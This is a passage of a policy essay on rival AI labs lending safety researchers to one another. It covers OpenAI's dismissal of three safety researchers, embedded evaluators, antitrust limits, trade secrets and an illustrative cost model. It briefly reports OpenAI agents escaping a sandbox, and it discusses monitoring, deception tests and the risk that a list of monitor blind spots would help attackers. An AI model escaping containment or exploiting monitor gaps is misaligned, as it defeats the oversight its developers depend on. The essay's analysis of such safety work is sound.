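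OpenAI first said that the three researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give specific reasons or connect the dismissals to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In a later statement, OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and maintained that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press).

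The three give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their joint letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they leaked to the press or went outside the mandates of their jobs. They write that Balesni checked in with managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang's case did not involve outsiders. OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which she says it had given her for recruiting and failed to remove when she asked. According to the letter, she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

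No outsider can settle this. OpenAI has given no details that anyone could check, though employers often keep the reasons for a dismissal private. The letter comes from people defending their reputations, but it went to committees that could compare it with OpenAI's records, so making it up outright would be risky.

OpenAI's statement refers to "established company procedures", but the letter says that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". If the letter is right, Korbak had to decide day to day what an outside investigator could see, and his employer could judge differently afterward. SEMATECH's participation agreement had covered such questions before most of the assignees arrived. Korbak and Balesni stayed on their employer's payroll and in its offices, but their position still depended on managers trusting their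 discretion. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, but critics have complained about the access auditors get.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, promised to let outside evaluators work inside their labs with access like an employee's. Days later, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for such arrangements, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported.

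Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that an embedded evaluator can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk directly to employees. This is the closest the labs have come to an assignee's working conditions. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

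Anthropic then began to give METR employee-like access, which its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that Anthropic has no veto over what the six publish, while EconoTimes stressed that the company can require redactions. Both are right, because Anthropic can't change METR's conclusion but can redact the evidence readers would need to test it.

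On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot gave assessors much more restricted access than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but made the same complaint. He noted that OpenAI presented the program as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary pledges that companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

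According to Anthropic's description of the Accord, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That pledge does not by itself require a lab to tell its rivals what they find.

Whether an evaluator's findings change anything depends partly on where a company puts its own safety staff. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models and moved the work on biological and cyber risks into the groups that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the argument for this, that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten. SEMATECH's members faced a similar choice over where to put returning engineers, and the Navy's chip facility did well by putting its returning staff in charge of the machine they had worked on. If safety researchers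 sit with the builders, an outside finding reaches the builders more directly, but it may go to a manager whose main job is to ship the model.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models from several companies, so what it learns at one lab can improve its tests of another. After the 2025 cross-lab tests, OpenAI wrote that more standardized tests would make such exercises easier to repeat. It also described the UK institute and its American counterpart as particularly valuable for this work.

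Loans of lab staff to government institutes are harder to find. People move between the two, but they do it by resigning from one and being hired by the other. Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019, later led a team at the UK institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Her path resembles an assignee's tour, except that no employer had arranged her return or planned how she would use what she had learned.

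### Researchers who change labs

Safety researchers often move permanently between labs, and these moves are the only regular way their tacit knowledge reaches a competitor. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead its work on controlling future AI systems, both went to Anthropic in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that by August about half of OpenAI's safety staff had left over a period of months, though not all went to rivals. Korbak moved from Anthropic, where he had applied methods for aligning language models, to OpenAI.

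The lab that loses such a person gets nothing in return and has good reason to limit what the person takes along. William Spencer warned SEMATECH's members about losing returning engineers to competitors. For safety as a whole the loss may be smaller, since the new employer gains what the old one loses. But people move because of pay, friendships and disagreements over policy, rather than because anyone has judged which lab most needs to learn a particular method. Leike, for example, complained when he moved that OpenAI had let safety take second place to products.

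### What carried a method from one lab to another

The sparse autoencoder is a clear case of one lab taking up another's published safety research. It is a second, simpler network that researchers train to break a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues, 2023) applied the technique to a very small language model. The following year, OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao and colleagues, 2024) cited that paper, applied the technique to GPT-4 and released code. The technique spread mostly through papers, including work on a similar method that researchers outside the big labs published at about the same time as Anthropic's. It is well suited to publication because it consists of mathematics and software, and anyone with a model to study can check whether it runs.

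OpenAI also took one of its tests of hidden instructions from a paper by Toyer and colleagues and ran it on Claude, again needing only the paper.

Labs can copy a safety commitment faster than they can put it into practice. Amodei made a pledge on embedded evaluators in a public essay, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI within days, which Mowshowitz reads as a direct response. Two months later, OpenAI's first version of the practice was still narrower than the one at Anthropic, where METR's staff already had desks.

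Sharing through publication is hardest to separate from sharing through hiring in the work on chain-of-thought monitoring. Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni started a position paper on the subject with researchers from across the industry, and two of them were its lead authors. OpenAI then hired Korbak to work on chain-of-thought monitoring. Any lab could read the paper, but OpenAI also employed three of the people who had written it. Balesni was trying to turn the paper's argument into commitments between companies when OpenAI dismissed him.

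## Placing safety staff in a rival AI lab

SEMATECH's assignees worked at a shared site in Austin that no chipmaker owned. An engineer from Intel might sit next to one from Motorola, but neither worked in the other's fab, and each company decided what its people could bring. If OpenAI lent a safety researcher to Anthropic, the researcher would work among Anthropic's models, code and plans, and Anthropic would have to decide day by day what the researcher could see.

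### Three designs

AI labs could set up a shared institute, with its own computers and its own models to study, and staff it with researchers from every member lab. One lab could place a researcher inside a rival for a fixed period. Or two labs could each host one of the other's researchers at the same time.

| Design | What a visitor could learn | Closest precedent in chipmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Shared institute | Methods that the members develop together | SEMATECH |
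| Placement inside a rival | How the rival builds, tests and monitors its own models | Assignees at suppliers' plants; Selete's engineers at a Hitachi laboratory |
| Reciprocal swap | The same, in both directions | None |

SEMATECH is good evidence only about the shared institute, not about placing staff inside a rival. Its assignees spent time inside other companies once the consortium turned to equipment, but those companies were suppliers that wanted to sell machines to chipmakers. Selete, the Japanese consortium that Ham and colleagues studied, came closer to placing staff with a rival, because its clean room was at a laboratory of one member, Hitachi. But its engineers tested suppliers' machines there, not Hitachi's chips. Rivals can evidently work at a competitor's site when the work has little to do with the competitor's own products, but safety work inside an AI lab is mostly about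 that lab's products.

When two labs swap researchers, each has a reason to treat its visitor well, since the other lab can treat its own visitor the same way. But the labs must first agree that the visits are worth about the same, which is hard to judge before either researcher has seen anything. SEMATECH's members didn't need such an agreement, because their engineers in Austin contributed to a shared pool of knowledge.

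### Published proposals

There seems to be no detailed public plan for rival AI labs to lend one another safety staff. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists seven ways for labs to work together directly: joint testing, incident reports, exchange of safety methods, shared computing, joint development of models for safety tests, agreed pauses and common standards. The list doesn't include staff exchanges, but Felstead wants labs to trade expertise in a more hands-on way than through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members share some safety information. Shared computing and jointly built test models would provide much of what a shared institute needs, but not its staff.

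OpenAI's charter goes further than any of these. OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-minded project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Assisting would presumably mean sending people. As Felstead points out, though, the charter doesn't define which projects qualify or how close they must be.

Other proposals would place outsiders other than competitors inside the labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed writing embedded evaluators into law. Some researchers have also suggested an international consortium of developers and outside evaluators to divide up testing.

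Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for being inside a lab. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the argument holds for any outsider.

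It also partly supports placing a rival's researcher in a lab. A visiting researcher can use what they learn on their own lab's models, whereas an evaluator has no models of its own. But a visitor would be a poor judge of the host. Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. A researcher from a competitor could meet that rule and still own shares in the competitor, which might gain if the host did badly.

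Felstead argues that cooperation would help labs find one another's blind spots, avoid repeating mistakes and gain a stake in one another's standards. One argument against a shared institute is that it could reduce the variety of research. *Collaborative R&D*, a 1990s review of American research policy, warned that an industry which settles early on a single vision risks "collective myopia" and may overlook promising lines of research. AI safety is a young field, and nobody knows which methods will still work on much more capable models, so five labs taking different approaches might discover more than a single institute with an agreed plan would. Members also need their own research to absorb joint results, so an institute would have to add to the labs' safety teams rather than replace them.

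### What rivals could share

Tests are the easiest safety work to share, as Anthropic and OpenAI showed in 2025. A test for deception helps a competitor find faults in its model without making the model more capable. The main risk is that a test becomes useless if its questions leak into training data.

AI labs would benefit from pooling incident reports, as SEMATECH's members did from freely discussing machine breakdowns. But a report can also expose a lab to lawsuits and drive away customers. SEMATECH circulated embarrassing figures without names. That would work badly for a handful of AI labs, because an incident unusual enough to be worth reporting would often reveal which lab it came from.

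Monitoring software may be harmless to share, but a list of what a lab's monitors miss would be valuable to an attacker. Training methods are the hardest to share, because the techniques that make a model follow its developers' intentions more reliably often make it a better product too. A lab therefore has the same reason to guard them as a chipmaker had to guard its process flow.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's report on how far AI was speeding up its research suggest what information labs are unwilling to share. When a committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf. White wrote that the material could accelerate other developers, and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. In a reply of the same title, sent the same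 day, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked to see it in confidence. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition with their peers ahead of public safety. If Anthropic hesitates to show this evidence to legislators, it is very unlikely to show it to an employee of OpenAI.

Safety tests are easy to share, but they are mostly software, so labs can share them without lending staff. The knowledge that does require a person lies largely in training and in the daily running of monitors, where labs are most secretive. Between the two, assignees can adapt a monitoring tool to a new system, investigate an incident, or judge whether a strange test result is a real fault. SEMATECH found a similar middle ground when it moved from process recipes to suppliers' equipment. AI labs could do the same by lending people to joint projects with the outside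 organizations that build tests and monitoring tools.

### Whether the home lab gains

A chipmaker that adopted a better cleaning step got more good chips from each wafer. Some safety methods also bring a practical benefit to the lab that adopts them. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a sandbox, an isolated test environment. A method that prevents such a pause saves expensive computing time, so a returning researcher should easily find people who want it.

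Other methods take time. Suppose a lab releases a new model every 13 weeks and a returner recommends a two-week test. If the lab can't run the test alongside other work, the test takes up about 15 percent of the cycle, and any fault it finds delays the release further. SEMATECH's returners sometimes asked a plant manager to stop the line for a day, but the stoppage could raise output afterward. A safety researcher may be asking for a delay that helps only the public, while competitors gain customers.

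Amodei believes labs also gain in reputation. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He is a chief executive describing his own strategy, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that outsiders can see. It would give a lab little reason to adopt a better alarm threshold for an internal monitor, which is the sort of improvement an assignee would bring back.

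### How long a tour should last

Two-year assignments made sense for equipment that a fab would use for much of a decade. AI models change far faster. According to White, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. A researcher who began a two-year assignment in the summer of 2025 would still have been away when METR published that finding.

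Very short tours have a different weakness, because a newcomer needs time to become useful. A simple formula shows the trade-off:

**K = (h ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−(L − s) ÷ h))**

L is the length of the tour in months, s is the time spent settling in, when the visitor learns nothing worth taking home, and h is the time in which knowledge loses half its value. K is the amount of knowledge that is still current on return, measured in months of fresh learning. Suppose settling in takes two months and knowledge loses half its value every six months:

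| Length of tour | Knowledge still current on return (K) | K per month away |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.9 | 0.31 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| 12 months | 5.9 | 0.49 |
| 24 months | 8.0 | 0.33 |

Researchers on the longest tour still bring back the most knowledge in total, but the home lab gains more per month of absence from tours of six months or a year. This result depends on the assumed numbers. Knowledge of a particular model may lose half its value in less than six months, while friendships and a sense of how others think last much longer. Visitors could also report home during the tour, as SEMATECH's assignees did, so that less of what they learn is out of date when it reaches the home lab. But short tours give people less time to build trust, and the norm of contributing took years to develop in Austin.

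### Who could act on the advice

AI labs should understand returning staff more easily than some chipmakers did, because each lab already employs safety researchers. The returning researchers' lack of authority is a bigger problem. Unlike the Navy's assignees, who took charge of the machine they had worked on, a safety researcher who returns to a team that writes reports could recommend a new monitor but not install it. Senior executives would have to agree to a recommendation to postpone a release.

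A lab could prepare for this before the tour by choosing a manager who runs the relevant system to receive the results. At SEMATECH, William Spencer had members state in advance what they expected from a project and what they would commit to it, and the same rule would suit AI labs. The returning staff member would then be asking the lab to do something it had already planned for.

### Antitrust law and joint research

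Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. As Felstead explains, courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal in themselves. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Joint research normally falls under the rule of reason.

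Companies used to avoid joint research with competitors. Federal policy was hostile to it through much of the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Collaborative R&D*, and private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their actual damages. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 confirmed that the rule of reason applies to joint research, and it limited liability to actual damages for companies that notify the government of their venture. American companies formed 575 research joint ventures between 1985 and 1994. Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993 and to organizations that develop standards in 2004.

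A shared safety institute would fit the act about as well as SEMATECH's research did. A one-way placement or a swap might qualify if both labs contributed to a defined research project, but a general visit to see how a rival works probably would not. The act also excludes exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing unless the research requires them. It excludes most agreements that limit members' independent research too. Labs could therefore register a project to build better tests for deception, but not an agreement to train less capable models.

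The 2004 amendment protects a standards organization only if the organization follows open and balanced procedures, and it does not protect the companies that take part. The standards body that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are planning would therefore not by itself protect the three labs.

### The slowdown suit and the request for a waiver

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to coordinate on slowing their models' improvement, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic and the other three companies in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the public statements amounted to an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions.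 They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

The plaintiffs must show an agreement. Companies that separately decide to slow down break no antitrust law, however similar their reasons. Public statements of support on the same day hint at an agreement but fall well short of a contract. If a court did find an agreement to hold back products, the companies would be in serious difficulty, because courts usually condemn that kind of restraint without weighing its benefits.

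Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to attach an exemption to a defense bill. The administration was unsympathetic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the companies' request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than the waiver Amodei had requested. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and antitrust exemptions at once. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern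 the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" but accepted that safety talks could go ahead under a suitable structure.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Others expected Congress to write a clumsy rule that new technology would soon make obsolete. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding endangered the public. If courts can't weigh safety against competition, safety benefits alone can't justify an agreement under the rule of reason. That expert preferred guidance that the agencies can amend or withdraw.

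The Chamber is a business lobby, and it did not name the experts or count their votes. It also asked them about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Their objections are much weaker against labs that lend one another researchers to improve a test. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

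A staff exchange becomes legally risky if conversation drifts from how to test a model to when to release it. SEMATECH's by-laws barred its members from discussing pricing and marketing, and an AI exchange would need a similar ban covering release dates, prices and computing budgets. The labs could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would be particularly useful now, because the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024. They were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). But a letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, so registration under the 1984 act would still be worthwhile.

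Each lab would also have to decide on its own how to act on what its staff learned. Felstead considers a scheme in which several labs hire the same auditor and all promise to pause if any lab's model fails a test, and warns that it could work like an agreement to restrict output. A staff exchange would run the same risk if its members promised to act together on its findings. Rivals may therefore tell each other that a model needs more work, but they can't safely agree to share the commercial losses from delaying it.

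### Whether the host could hire the visitor

SEMATECH could hire an assignee only with the home firm's consent. A similar rule would matter more to AI labs, because the host would compete directly for the same people and could use a six-month visit to assess and recruit them. Pay offers can be very large. Felstead cites a Bloomberg report that Meta hired one AI specialist from Apple with a package worth over $200 million.

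The law on such rules has become much stricter since 1987. In 2010 the Justice Department sued six technology companies, including Google and Intel, over promises not to cold-call one another's employees. The companies settled, and four of them later agreed to pay $415 million to end a suit by employees. In 2016 the department announced that it would criminally prosecute companies for agreeing not to hire each other's staff, unless the agreement served a legitimate joint project.

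Courts are more lenient when a restriction is a reasonable part of a genuine collaboration. In *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), a federal appeals court applied the rule of reason and upheld a no-recruiting agreement between two nurse-staffing companies that also worked together. A rule barring the host from recruiting named visitors during their tours and for a few months afterward would have a fair chance of being upheld, but an agreement among five labs never to hire one another's safety staff would not. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, also voids most contract terms that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the labs could not easily restrict the visitors directly.

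A home lab can avoid the legal problem by making people want to return. Without any agreement with a rival, it could promise them a promotion or a bonus, as Spencer urged SEMATECH's members to do.

### Trade secrets and model security

A company keeps its legal rights in a trade secret only if it takes reasonable steps to protect it. It can still meet that standard if it shows the secret to a visitor under a confidentiality agreement, but the visitor can't forget the secret afterward. If the visitor's home lab later releases a model with a similar feature, the host may suspect theft, and the home lab would have to show that it developed the feature independently.

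The home lab's lawyers might therefore keep the returning employee away from any project close to the host's work. That would be prudent, but it would also separate the employee from the colleagues who could use the knowledge. A shared institute largely avoids this problem, because its members can agree at the start that everyone may take home whatever the institute produces. In a placement or a swap, the labs would need a written list of methods the visitor may take home, and would have to update it as the work changed.

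Hosts would also worry about their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copied them could run the model without having paid to develop it. A partial solution is for visitors to work as METR's staff do at Anthropic, on the premises and with company equipment, so that the host can limit and record what they do. But METR doesn't build competing models. A visitor from a rival lab who never touched the weights could still remember which experiments had failed, which might save the home lab months.

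### Reporting wrongdoing

A visitor might discover that the host was ignoring a serious danger. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 would protect a visitor who revealed a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It would not protect a visitor who told the home lab, a journalist or an outside evaluator, and it offers little help when the conduct is dangerous but legal.

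California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) goes further by protecting employees who assess or manage the most serious AI risks when they report a substantial danger to public safety. But a visitor works for the home lab, not the host, so the act might not cover them. The host could end the placement. The home lab might also want the visitor to stay quiet if it had staff at the host and feared retaliation.

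Even an honest report would arouse suspicion, because the visitor's employer would benefit from the host's embarrassment. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how quickly an employer and its staff can come to disagree about what staff may tell outsiders, even when no competitor is involved. The exchange agreement would therefore need to name an independent body that visitors could approach and specify what that body may publish. The terms of METR's work at Anthropic offer a useful model because they let METR disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether important findings depended on the redacted material.

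### An illustration with numbers

The following design is an illustration with invented figures, not a forecast. It uses a shared institute because that arrangement is closest to SEMATECH. Five labs each keep six people there, the same number of staff METR has at Anthropic, on six-month tours. Every three months, three people from each lab go home and three others replace them, so the 15 newcomers always join 15 colleagues who have been there for three months. The institute has 30 visitors at a time and 60 over a year.

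Each group of newcomers forms five teams of three, with each member from a different lab. A team spends its six months on one project, such as a test for sabotage or a tool for monitoring agents. That makes 20 projects a year, and a lottery decides which 12 each lab has someone on. Before a project starts, every lab names a receiver for it. The receiver is the manager who runs the system that would use the result, and sets aside engineers and computing time for it.

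An adoption counts only if the method is running in the lab's own training or monitoring within a year of the project's end, and an outside evaluator has checked. With 20 projects and five labs, there are 100 possible adoptions, 60 of them where the lab had someone on the project. Suppose the chances are as follows:

| Step | Lab had someone on the project | Lab had nobody on it |
|---|---|---|
| The project produces something usable | 50% | 50% |
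| The result can be made to fit the lab's systems | 60% | 40% |
| The receiver installs it within a year | 50% | 25% |
| All three | 15% | 5% |
| Expected adoptions | 9 of 60 | 2 of 40 |

The labs would make 11 adoptions in all. At the lower rate, the 60 cases with an assignee would have produced three adoptions instead of nine, so sending people would account for six of the nine. If each placement costs $2 million a year in pay and computing, the total is $60 million, or $10 million for each extra adoption. That would be cheap for a method that prevented a major accident but expensive for a slightly better test.

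One year would not be enough to show that the assignees had made a difference. With these numbers, the gap between 15 and 5 percent is about 1.7 times its standard error after one year, so chance could plausibly produce it, and about 2.5 times after two. The real uncertainty would be larger than these figures imply, because one manager's attitude can affect many adoptions at the same lab. The lottery at least prevents labs from sending people only to projects whose results they already intended to use.

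The design is easy to break:

| Change to the assumptions | Expected adoptions among the 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| One in five returners resigns at once | 7.8 |
| Half the results go out of date before anyone can install them | 4.5 |
| Receivers lack authority and install only a fifth as many | 1.8 |
| All three problems together | 0.8 |

Weak receivers do the most damage here, partly because the assumed drop is so steep. The worry is still realistic, because a receiver who can approve a new test may have no power to postpone a release.

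A small lab would struggle to take part. Sending 12 people a year is manageable for a lab with 150 safety researchers, but a lab with 20 would have more than a quarter of them away at any one time. *Collaborative R&D* identified the same problem in earlier consortia, where rotating staff could cost more than smaller firms could afford.

A security leak could end the program early. If each tour carried a 1 percent chance of a serious leak, 60 tours a year would carry a 45 percent chance of at least one. If the chance per tour were 0.1 percent, the yearly chance would be about 6 percent. Leaks would probably do less harm at an institute than in a placement, where visitors see a rival's own systems, but a single leak could be enough to make a lab withdraw.

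The count of adoptions could also mislead. A lab might adopt nine easy-to-run tests, reject the one method that would have delayed its next model, and still report a high count. The outside evaluator would also need to record which methods each lab rejected and the receiver's reasons.
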